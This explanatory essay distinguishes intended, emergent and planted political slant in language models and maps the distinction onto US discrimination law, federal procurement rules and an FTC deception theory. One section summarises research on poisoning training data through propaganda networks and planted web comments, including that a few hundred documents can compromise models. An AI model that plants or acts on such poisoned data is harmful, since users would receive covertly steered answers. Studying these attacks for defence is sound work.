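# Telling Intended from Emergent Political Slant in Language Models with the Methods of Discrimination Law

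## What are intended and emergent slant?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, draft documents and think through public questions. Researchers have tested the politics of these systems since the first ones reached the public, mostly by giving them opinion surveys. Lerner and Yvon (2026) review that work in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* and find broad agreement that the models lean left, though they add that survey answers can change when a question is reworded slightly.

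Slant, or lean, is a measurable tendency of a model's outputs to favour one political side, whatever the cause. A developer may have intended the lean, produced it by accident while pursuing another goal, or passed it on from the training text. Outsiders may also have introduced it. To tell these cases apart, one has to know at which stages of building an assistant people make decisions that could shift its politics.

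### How developers build an assistant

Commercial developers disclose little about their training text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the origins of that text as "complex, layered, and opaque". The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, released its Olmo 3 models with the data and code for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages, and most assistants go through similar ones.

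The work starts with choosing the text. The Olmo team took 38.7 billion documents from the web and removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) then assigned each document to one of 24 topics, among them "Politics", and a second classifier scored its quality. The team trained the quality classifier on examples, using mainly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text. To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and picked the mixture predicted to have the best average result on a set of benchmark tests. That mixture contained far more science and software text than the web does. None of these criteria is political, but the choice of benchmarks affected how much political text the model would see, and the choice of examples affected which political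 pages would count as good.

Next, in pretraining, the model processes the chosen text, nearly six trillion word fragments in the case of Olmo 3, and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict each next fragment. This produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer a question. The main political decision at this stage is how much weight to give different texts, since developers repeat text they value and drop text they do not. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, developers drop the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and include the top 5% seven times.

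Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model first imitates example conversations, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and then practises on tasks that earn a reward. Paid human raters can judge which answer is better, or another model can do so by applying written principles. Somebody therefore decides who writes the examples, whom to hire as raters, what to tell them, and what the principles say. OpenAI, for instance, publishes a rulebook called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. It also describes a grading model that scores answers against the rulebook's standard of objectivity, and people at OpenAI had to decide what that standard requires.

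Three further parts sit around the finished model, and a company can change each of them without retraining it.

- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or the deployer (a company that builds a product on someone else's model), places before every conversation. A few sentences there can be enough to move the politics of the answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used system prompts to obtain a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each of their topics.
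- Safety filters are separate classifiers that check requests and answers and block those that score too high for toxicity or danger. People choose the labels that the filter learns from, and the score at which it blocks.
- Web retrieval lets an assistant search for pages and draw on them in its answer. Here the decision concerns which sources to search and which to rank first. OpenAI left web search out of its bias evaluation because retrieval and source selection run on separate systems, so a good score there says nothing about how the same assistant behaves with search switched on.

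### What slant looks like

The most obvious form of slant is a stated opinion, where the model presents a political view as its own. Framing is harder to spot. Phan and colleagues point out that a sentence that says a speech was well received and then mentions its controversial claims leaves a worse impression than one that gives the same facts in the reverse order.

Unequal refusal and unequal effort show up only when somebody compares two requests. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, for a harsh critique of Christianity and for the same critique of Islam. For Christianity the model produced a long catalogue of harms. For Islam it declined what it called a blanket attack and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements. The first half of that difference is a matter of refusal and the second a matter of effort: an assistant can accept both requests and still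 write one essay with conviction and the other with a caveat in every paragraph. (Treating Islam as the left's topic and Christianity as the right's is the researchers' own coding, and a reader may dispute it.)

An assistant can show one of these forms without the others. For example, it may never state an opinion but still refuse one side more often. OpenAI's evaluation scores several of the forms separately for this reason. OpenAI found that its models seldom refused political questions, and that when bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, one-sided coverage or language that amplified the user's own charged wording.

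### Intended, emergent and planted slant

Slant is *intended* when the developer made the choice that produced it at least partly because of its political direction. This does not require secrecy or ill will. A chatbot openly sold as conservative has an intended slant, and so does a model whose developer tilted it in the sincere belief that this corrected an error. One test is whether the developer would have made the same choice if the lean had run the other way. Knowing about a lean does not by itself make it intended. A lean that a developer discovers and leaves in place is intended if they leave it because they welcome its direction, but not if they leave it because repairs are expensive.

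*Emergent* slant is slant that the developer did not seek. One of its two kinds is *inherited* slant, which the model picks up from training text that leans politically. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from the training sets of three open model families. In Olmo 3's main pretraining text, 3.8% of the documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right, and left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones in every other set. The great majority of documents had no detectable lean. The classifier makes mistakes, but on news articles it missed left-leaning pieces more often than right-leaning ones, which would understate the imbalance.

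Emergent slant is a *by-product* if it follows from a choice the developer made for another reason. Quality filtering is a well-documented case. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. Newspapers from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, as did those from counties that leaned Democratic. The political difference is a simple correlation, which may be due to city life and education. This hardly matters for a model's slant, because a filter that scores urban prose higher will let in more of whatever politics urban writers have. OpenAI also could not have defended the preference as one for accuracy, since the filter scored reliable and unreliable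 news outlets similarly. Gururangan and colleagues call the result an "unintended consequence".

*Planted* slant is slant that an outsider deliberately put into a model without the developer's knowledge. It needs its own name because it was intended, but not by the developer. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a model for European languages, discusses the Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators concluded that the network's apparent aim was to flood the training data of language models, and only secondarily to reach human readers.

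Ordinary state media fall close to the line between inherited and planted slant, because the same text could produce either, depending on the publisher's purpose. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, trace government-coordinated news from open training sets to the answers of commercial models. State media make up a large share of the web data in some languages, as much as 17.8% in Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). The slant is inherited if a government publishes such articles to persuade its own citizens and a developer's crawler happens to collect them, and planted if the government publishes them to reach models.

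### Why "designer or data" is too simple

People choose a model's training data, which complicates the distinction, common in public arguments, between slant the company put there and slant the model absorbed from the internet. The TildeOpen team filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text partly because of its political content, as it did not want a model with one-sided content about the war in Ukraine or about gay and transgender people. A team that leaves the same articles in has also made a choice, though perhaps without noticing. Some training data was also never on the open web in the form used for training. Ceron and colleagues found the steepest imbalance, about 6.3 left-leaning documents to each right-leaning one, in the example conversations that the Olmo team had assembled for post-training. That collection is meant to teach skills such as general chat and the use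 of software tools, so the imbalance is in the developers' own material but is not evidence that they wanted it.

The first explanation fails in a similar way, because post-training has effects that nobody wanted. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, show this with non-political questions. They asked models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and counted how often one answer dominated. In the Olmo 3 base model, this happened on about 18% of the questions, rising to 36% after the first step of post-training and 52% after the last. One version of the model named the monarch butterfly every time. It is very unlikely that anyone at the Allen Institute intended this, and for most of these fixed answers Vo and colleagues could find no single training example that explained them.

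The stage at which a slant arises and the reason for it are separate matters. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) traces national preferences mainly to post-training. This shows that the developers' own work produced the shift, but not that they intended it.

### A running example

Suppose an assistant receives many pairs of requests for persuasive essays, one for a conservative position and one for the opposing liberal position, and refuses 12% of the conservative requests and 4% of the liberal ones. When asked to argue for stricter immigration limits, for example, it sometimes politely declines and offers a balanced overview, but it usually agrees to write the opposite essay. This difference could have arisen in at least four ways.

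If the developer uses the system prompt or the guidelines for raters to instruct the assistant or its trainers to turn down essays for conservative causes, the resulting slant is intended. A copy of the instruction would be strong evidence of that intent.

Alternatively, the refusals may come from a toxicity filter trained on skewed labels, which would make the slant a by-product. Raters disagree about what is toxic, partly along political lines. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that more conservative raters were less likely to judge anti-Black posts offensive and more likely to judge posts in African American English offensive. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) simulated moderation with the recorded judgements of 16,221 Americans. Moderation reduced the toxicity women perceived by 22.5% when 10% of the moderators were men, but by 12% when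 90% were. The study grouped people by sex, race and sexual orientation, so extending the result to party politics is an inference, but the mechanism would be the same. A filter trained on the ratings of mostly liberal raters could learn to classify conservative arguments as hostile. Even a filter with perfect labels might produce a slant as a by-product, if one side's posts were toxic more often. In a sample of election posts, *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) counted 21.4% of right-leaning and 18.9% of left-leaning posts as toxic. That gap is far too small to explain a threefold difference in refusals, which would point back to the labels.

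The third possibility is the balance of web text. If the pretraining text often set conservative positions beside words like "hateful", the base model would learn to associate the two. Post-training that taught the model to refuse hateful requests would then make it refuse requests on the conservative side more often. The political direction of the slant would come from the web text and the habit of refusing from the developer. Real cases are likely to be similarly mixed.

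Finally, outsiders may have planted text in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that comments posted on public web pages could end up in about 0.13% of the documents from a large web crawl, even after the usual filtering. In their experiments, planted text shifted small models towards favouring one of two rival companies, although post-training removed most of the effect in the larger of these models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Neither experiment planted a political pattern of refusals, so this is the least tested of the four explanations.

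All four histories can produce the same 12% and 4%. Discrimination law is a promising source of methods for telling them apart, because courts have long had to distinguish a purpose to treat groups differently (in US law, disparate treatment) from a neutral practice that burdens one group more (disparate impact). They have developed rules of proof and statistical tests for cases in which nobody admits a purpose. These methods apply to language models only by analogy, since most discrimination statutes do not protect political opinion or govern what a chatbot says.

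## Which rules depend on whether the slant was intended?

A few recent US federal rules directly address political slant in language models. The executive branch issued them, acting both as a buyer of AI systems and as an enforcer of consumer protection law. Some apply only if the developer intended the slant, so whether the refusals in the running example break a rule could depend on how they arose.

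### What federal agencies may buy

The main purchasing rule is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A false answer violates this principle whether or not the developer intended it. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs". The order makes an exception for judgments that the user asked for or can readily find out about.

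The word "intentionally" separates the possible histories of the 12% and 4% refusal rates. A developer who told raters to mark down essays for conservative causes intentionally encoded a political judgment. A developer whose toxicity filter learned from skewed labels intentionally installed a filter, but did not seek its political effect. Inherited and planted slant also seem to fall outside the ban, at least until the developer learns of them. The order does not define "intentionally", so it is unclear whether a developer who knows about a lean and keeps it has encoded it. (Discrimination law, which faced the same question long ago, distinguishes purpose from mere knowledge.)

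Under the exception, a vendor can intentionally slant a model and still comply with this part of the order by disclosing its ideological judgments through the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A chatbot openly built to be conservative could pass, while a model with a milder but hidden slant could fail. The open chatbot might still fail the requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and the order does not explain how to reconcile the two sentences.

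The order's examples apply a looser standard than its rule. In one, an image model changed the race or sex of historical figures. The White House attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy, which is at least a claim about purpose. In another, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. The order gives no evidence of what caused this difference in outputs, and a badly calibrated safety filter could produce it as easily as an instruction could.

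### Which documents agencies can ask for

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued instructions for applying the order. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), lists information that agencies must request from every vendor and more that they may request if the planned use calls for it. Most of the items can be sorted into evidence of purpose and evidence of effect, although the memorandum does not make that distinction.

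| Information from the vendor | Must or may request | Evidence of purpose | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Must | Weak: uses the developer forbids | None |
| Model, system or data cards (summaries of how a model was built and tested) | Must | Some: outline of training | Some: benchmark scores |
| User guides and tutorials | Must | None | None |
| Channel for user complaints | Must | None | Some: reports of biased answers |
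| System prompts | May | Strong: the developer's own instructions | None |
| Training steps that affect factual accuracy | May | Some: choices made in training | None |
| Types of output that filters block | May | Some: what the developer chose to restrict | Weak: where refusals are likely |
| Changes made to comply with state or foreign regulations | May | Strong: the reason for a change | None |
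| Bias evaluations, including paired prompts | May | Weak: what the developer knew | Strong: measured differences |
| Prompts, filters or training added by a reseller | May | Some: who made a change | None |

An agency that requests only the compulsory items might notice a lean from benchmark scores or complaints, but it would have almost no evidence that anybody intended it, even though the order's ban on encoding requires proof of intent. The optional items are more useful. A system prompt that tells the model to decline certain causes is strong evidence of intent. A system prompt without such instructions is much weaker evidence that nobody intended the slant, because the slant may have come from training.

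Neither list includes the instructions given to human raters or the internal discussions in which a developer weighed one training choice against another. These materials are the most likely to record a developer's reasons, so access to them matters greatly in disputes over intent. Vought also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights (the model's parameters). This hinders an inquiry into intent relatively little, because weights allow outsiders to study what a model does and how, but do not record why somebody trained it that way.

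Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to write these requirements into their purchasing policies. OMB advises them to make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum lapses two years after its date unless OMB extends it.

### How GSA moved away from intent

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies buy through, wrote several versions of a standard clause for language models, numbered 552.239-7001. The June 2026 draft required contractors to ensure that a model was developed and monitored in line with the Unbiased AI Principles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's analysis of that draft, describes its protections for contractors. A contractor would owe the cost of removing a model only if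 it had received specific written notice of a violation and failed to fix it. The government would also have to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the basis of the finding. The contractor would not have to hand over source code, model weights or trade secrets.

Under a notice-and-cure procedure, a vendor may not know before the notice that its assistant refuses more conservative requests than liberal ones. After the notice, it can no longer plead ignorance, and leaving the difference in place is a decision, though perhaps an innocent one. The agency then has less need to find out what the developer originally wanted, because it can act on the failure to fix the difference.

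Large technology companies still had serious problems with several provisions of the draft, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then issued a changed clause as a class deviation, a policy that agencies can use before formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026. The new clause drops the language against embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis.

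This version barely depends on intent. "Reasonable efforts" is a standard of care, closer to negligence than to purpose, so a contractor that never tested its toxicity filter for political effects might fall short without having wanted any. The government may also run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs. These provisions all concern effects, but the executive order still contains the word "intentionally", so a federal vendor now has to consider both effects and intent.

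The clause is in force, but GSA must still go through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, to make it a regulation. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not a contractor's purely internal use.

### The FTC's theory of deception

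Purchasing rules do not govern the assistants that the public uses, and Executive Order 14319 warns against regulating how models work in the private marketplace. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, addressed that market in July 2026 with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 had directed the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

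The FTC relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that affects their decisions. The FTC's case has four steps, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describe in detail.

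1. AI companies represent, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for accurate and useful answers. The FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Consumers come to expect this, and rely on it for medical, financial and personal questions. The FTC cites a figure that more than 90% of users do not check AI answers any further.
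3. A company deliberately trains or configures its system to pursue some other objective, and does not tell users. In the FTC's example, a developer trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.
4. The company can avoid liability through disclosure, but the disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service would not do, and the further the system departs from expectations, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

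Although Section 5 does not generally require proof that a company meant to deceive anyone, under this theory the FTC would have to establish what the company's objective was, because the alleged false promise is about that objective. The company's reason for adopting the objective does not matter. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) notes that the theory covers undisclosed ideological objectives whether the company adopted them freely or to satisfy a state law.

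The FTC contrasts such steering with hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical or resource limits. Hallucinations generally do not raise the same concern, because a company that tries to be accurate and fails has not misled anyone about what it was trying to do.

### Cases between steering and hallucination

Much political slant is neither a deliberate tilt nor a technical error, and by-product slant is the hardest case. The developer in the running example deliberately chose the toxicity filter for a purpose other than accuracy, but did not choose its political effect. Read narrowly, the proposal covers only hidden *ideological* objectives, so the developer does not violate it. Read broadly, it covers any undisclosed objective that users would not expect, so the filter could be a problem even if it treated both parties alike.

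The FTC's wording supports either reading. In its announcement, FTC (2026), it describes companies that distort outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". But in a passage that Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces, it calls for disclosure of "objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect", which could describe almost any safety measure. PPC Land observes that the FTC never defines the line between ordinary safety training and ideological steering. Many developers publish their safety policies, which may protect them on the broad reading, though the FTC's disclosure standard requires more than a policy page that few users open.

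Inherited slant is closer to hallucination, since the developer pursued no political objective. But a developer can often reduce it by changing the mix of training text, so it is not quite a technical limit. Once the developer has measured the slant, deciding not to spend money on reducing it begins to look like a choice, though hardly like steering. Planted slant is easier to classify because the developer did not know about it, so the developer's stated objective was honest.

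None of this fully protects developers whose models slant unintentionally. A company that advertises its assistant as politically balanced has made a claim about the product as well as about its own aims. If tests show a large slant, the FTC could bring an ordinary case for an unsupported claim without asking how the slant arose. It has already acted against companies that overstated the accuracy of an AI-text detector and the abilities of a "robot lawyer".

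The proposal also gives companies a reason to keep records. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their internal processes document decisions about steering and optimisation. Such records could help or hurt a developer's case, depending on whether they show that the slant was a by-product or intended.

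The FTC took comments until July 31, 2026, and does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final statement would only tell companies how the FTC reads Section 5, and the FTC would still have to prove each case.

### Objections to the FTC proposal

Some critics accept part of the theory. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a system pursues objectives materially different from those they expect. Sayyed considers several elements of the theory sound, but others a significant departure from how the FTC usually analyses deception.

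Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, want the FTC to withdraw the proposal altogether. Their joint comment, *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), first argues that there is no unaltered model for a developer to depart from. Accuracy has a clear meaning for a program that reads medical scans, because somebody can check the diagnosis. A single statement by a language model can also be true or false, but the model's behaviour as a whole, like a search engine's ranking, has no single correct form, and post-training always requires people to decide which answers they prefer. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by another law firm, ZwillGen, similarly accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how developers build these systems.

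This objection defeats any rule that compares a model with its supposedly natural state. It is weaker against a charge of deception, which requires only a promise and a hidden aim that contradicts it. If a company announced that it never adjusted its assistant for political reasons and then made such an adjustment, one could show that the announcement was false without an unaltered model for comparison. The digital-rights groups accept that the FTC may pursue false claims about what a product does. They disagree with the FTC over whether general marketing words such as "accurate" or "truth-seeking" amount to a promise about objectives. The groups point out that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect, and that the companies it quotes make noticeably different promises.

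Their second argument is that the rule requires officials to judge viewpoints. Officials would have to examine what a model said to decide whether it had suppressed accuracy, and the FTC's examples of distortion (correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity") come from one side of politics. The groups trace the proposal to the two executive orders, the first of which names ideas such as critical race theory and systemic racism as objectionable. They add that a later FTC could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines. Using examples from both parties would answer part of this complaint, but officials would still have to decide which answers to contested questions were accurate.

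The groups also don't think a required disclaimer would solve the problem. In their view, a notice that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy would force it to confess to a belief, whereas the law on compelled commercial speech generally allows only factual and uncontroversial disclosures. They prefer that companies publish material that already exists, such as the system prompt or the sources of training data. This is also the better remedy for an inquiry into intent, because it provides evidence instead of only the conclusion stated in a disclaimer.

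### How Moody v. NetChoice makes intent cut both ways

The free speech argument relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to include and how to arrange them, even when it uses algorithms to do so at enormous scale. It added that deciding the right mix of private speech is "no job for government".

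If the same reasoning covers language models, proof of intent helps both sides. A regulator who finds an instruction to favour one party has shown that the slant was deliberate, which Executive Order 14319 and the FTC proposal both require. The company can use the same instruction to show that the slant was an editorial choice, and so protected speech. If the slant is emergent, the company has a good defence against a rule that requires intent, but a weaker claim to have expressed anything. It would struggle to persuade a court both that it never chose the slant and that the slant is its editorial choice.

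The Court left open whether free speech law protects some kinds of algorithmic output. Justice Kagan's majority opinion set aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and not to any content standards of the platform. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, raised a case very close to the toxicity filter, in which a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model works out what is hateful. She asked whether a human being has then made an expressive choice. The status of by-product slant is therefore uncertain in free speech law, as it is in the FTC's theory.

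*Moody* is a limited guide because it concerned the arrangement of other people's posts and did not address text that a model writes. Free speech law does not protect misleading advertising, so a company cannot defend a false claim about its product by calling the product expressive. The government also has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that Executive Order 14319 may well be permissible for models that the government buys.

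### Colorado and the problem of correction

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so a company could be liable for effects it had not intended. The act did not list political opinion as a protected trait, but it matters to political slant because of the federal reaction to it.

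xAI, the developer of Grok, challenged the act in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate. By PPC Land's account, the court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the act or any amended version until the state had finished its rulemaking and the court had ruled. In May the legislature replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law centres on disclosure and consumer rights where companies use automated decision-making. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It has not abandoned effects entirely, at least as the FTC reads it: Inside Privacy reports that the FTC objects to potential liability for AI companies when their customers' use of a system leads to discriminatory outcomes.

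The FTC claims that such liability conflicts with federal law. It argues that a developer who fears being sued over unequal results may change accurate outputs to even them out, that doing so without telling users deceives them, and that a state cannot require what Section 5 forbids. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that the FTC has identified no state law that requires deception, and that a policy statement cannot override state law. The FTC's account of disclosure also weakens its argument, because a company could apparently satisfy both governments by adjusting its outputs for Colorado and telling users about it. No court has yet decided the point.

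A developer who discovers an emergent slant can remove it only by a deliberate choice made with politics in mind, and this difficulty underlies the dispute over state and federal power. If the developer in the running example retrains its filter to refuse 4% of requests from each side, that developer is steering the model on purpose. Users who expect equal treatment would probably not feel deceived, but those who believe the original refusals reflected a real difference in the requests might say the developer had put balance ahead of accuracy.

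## How does discrimination law define and prove intent?

American courts worked out much of the difference between intended and unintended discrimination in 1970s disputes over employment tests. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against an employer who apparently meant no harm. Five years later it upheld a test that Black applicants failed at four times the rate of white applicants. The outcomes differ because the Court decided the first case under an employment statute and the second under the Constitution.

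### Unlawful effects

Duke Power ran a power station in North Carolina where, until 1965, Black employees could work only in the Labor Department. The best-paid jobs in Labor paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the departments where white employees worked. When the company ended this policy, it began requiring a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. It also introduced two aptitude tests on the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

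In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company while accepting that it might not have meant to discriminate, since it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. Duke Power had not studied whether its diploma and test requirements were related to the work, and employees without diplomas were doing well in the departments concerned. The Court reasoned that good intentions do not excuse a requirement that holds back a minority group and does not measure ability to do the job.

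This is the origin of disparate impact, a theory Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, sets out the three steps of a claim.

1. The complaining party shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
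3. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. (This step is not in *Griggs*. It goes back to a 1975 case, *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*.)

In the running example, with its refusal rates of 12% and 4%, the particular practice might be the toxicity filter. The complaining party would have to show that the filter causes the gap, not just that the gap exists, for example by comparing refusals with the filter on and off. The developer would answer that the filter keeps abuse out of the product. The complaining party could then propose a filter trained on labels from a more politically mixed group of raters. If that filter blocked as much abuse at a similar cost and with a smaller gap, and the developer still refused to use it, the developer would lose. None of these steps requires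 finding out why the developer chose the original labels.

### Unlawful purposes

The police in Washington, D.C. required recruits to score at least 40 out of 80 on a test of verbal ability. Rejected Black applicants argued that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and an appeals court agreed because Black applicants failed more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court reversed in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). It held that the Constitution prohibits only purposeful discrimination, so an unequal effect does not make a neutral rule unconstitutional. It warned that the opposite rule might invalidate a range of taxes, welfare rules and licensing requirements that burden poor people more than rich people and the average Black person more than the average white person.

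Unequal effects can still be evidence of purpose. In this case, other evidence outweighed them. The police department had tried hard to recruit Black officers, 44% of its recent recruits were Black, and the test was clearly related to the training course.

Rules about political slant differ in a similar way. Executive Order 14319, which bans judgments that a developer "intentionally" encodes, resembles the constitutional rule. The General Services Administration's contract clause, with its "reasonable efforts" and automated tests for bias, is closer to *Griggs*.

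### Purpose and knowledge

If discrimination law requires purpose, courts must decide how to treat people who foresee a harmful effect but act for another reason. Massachusetts ranked military veterans who passed a civil service examination above all other candidates, whatever their scores. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, had the second-highest score on one examination but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Legislators must have known that most veterans were men. Feeney argued that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they choose to do.

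The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). It held that to prove a discriminatory purpose, a plaintiff must show that the decision-maker chose or reaffirmed a policy at least partly "because of" the harm it would do to a group. Going ahead "in spite of" that harm is not enough. Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans and accepted that doing so would harm women. The preference also disadvantaged many men, which helped the state's case. Justice Stevens counted about 1.9 million such men, against about 3 million women, and thought this enough to refute the claim that the rule was meant to favour men.

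A developer that knows its raters lean left and keeps them for their accuracy is in much the same position as Massachusetts. It keeps them in spite of their lean, so any resulting slant is emergent. The word "reaffirmed" makes the decision to keep raters relevant as well as the decision to hire them, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying that it did not know their politics when it hired them.

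Several facts could change that conclusion. If a manager also welcomed the leftward effect, the choice was partly "because of" it, and the raters' accuracy would not excuse the choice. The developer's explanation would be less believable if the developer had never measured accuracy, or had measured it against an answer key that the same raters wrote. It would look worse still if the developer had turned down an equally accurate, more balanced group at the same price. None of this is conclusive. The Supreme Court accepted that an inevitable effect can support a strong inference that somebody wanted it, but called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof".

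Other areas of law define intent differently. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as assault, a person also intends a result that they know is substantially certain. Executive Order 14319 does not define "intentionally", so a court could follow either definition. It would probably clear the developer under *Feeney* but might not under tort law.

Rinehart, in a critical note on these decisions, argues that the purpose test places an extraordinary burden on plaintiffs because legislators no longer make discriminatory motives public. Companies have even less reason to publish theirs. The Supreme Court has acknowledged that plaintiffs usually have to prove intent from objective facts, and the courts have developed several ways of organising those facts.

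### How certain a court must be

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to prove intent by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that intent is more likely than not. This is far less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires, but it is more than showing that intent is the most likely of several explanations. Suppose the evidence in the running example leaves a 40% chance that the developer sought the slant, a 30% chance that it came only from skewed labels, a 20% chance that it came only from web text, and a 10% chance that outsiders planted it. The plaintiff loses even though intent is the most likely single explanation, because there is a 60% chance that the developer did not seek the slant.

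Courts do not usually put numbers on such judgments, but the example shows why a plaintiff needs to rule out rival explanations as well as support their own. It also shows that failing to prove intent does not prove that a slant is emergent.

### Testing the stated reason

In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out a three-stage procedure for cases without direct evidence. McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, who then took part in a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. When Green later applied for an advertised job as a mechanic, the company turned him down, citing the protest.

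1. The applicant shows that they belong to a protected group, were qualified, and applied for an open job, and that the employer rejected them and went on looking for people with similar qualifications. These facts rule out the most common innocent reasons, such as the lack of a vacancy.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason. It only has to produce evidence of one, and does not have to persuade the court that the reason is true.
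3. The applicant tries to show that the reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that covers the real one. In Green's case, it would have been especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious.

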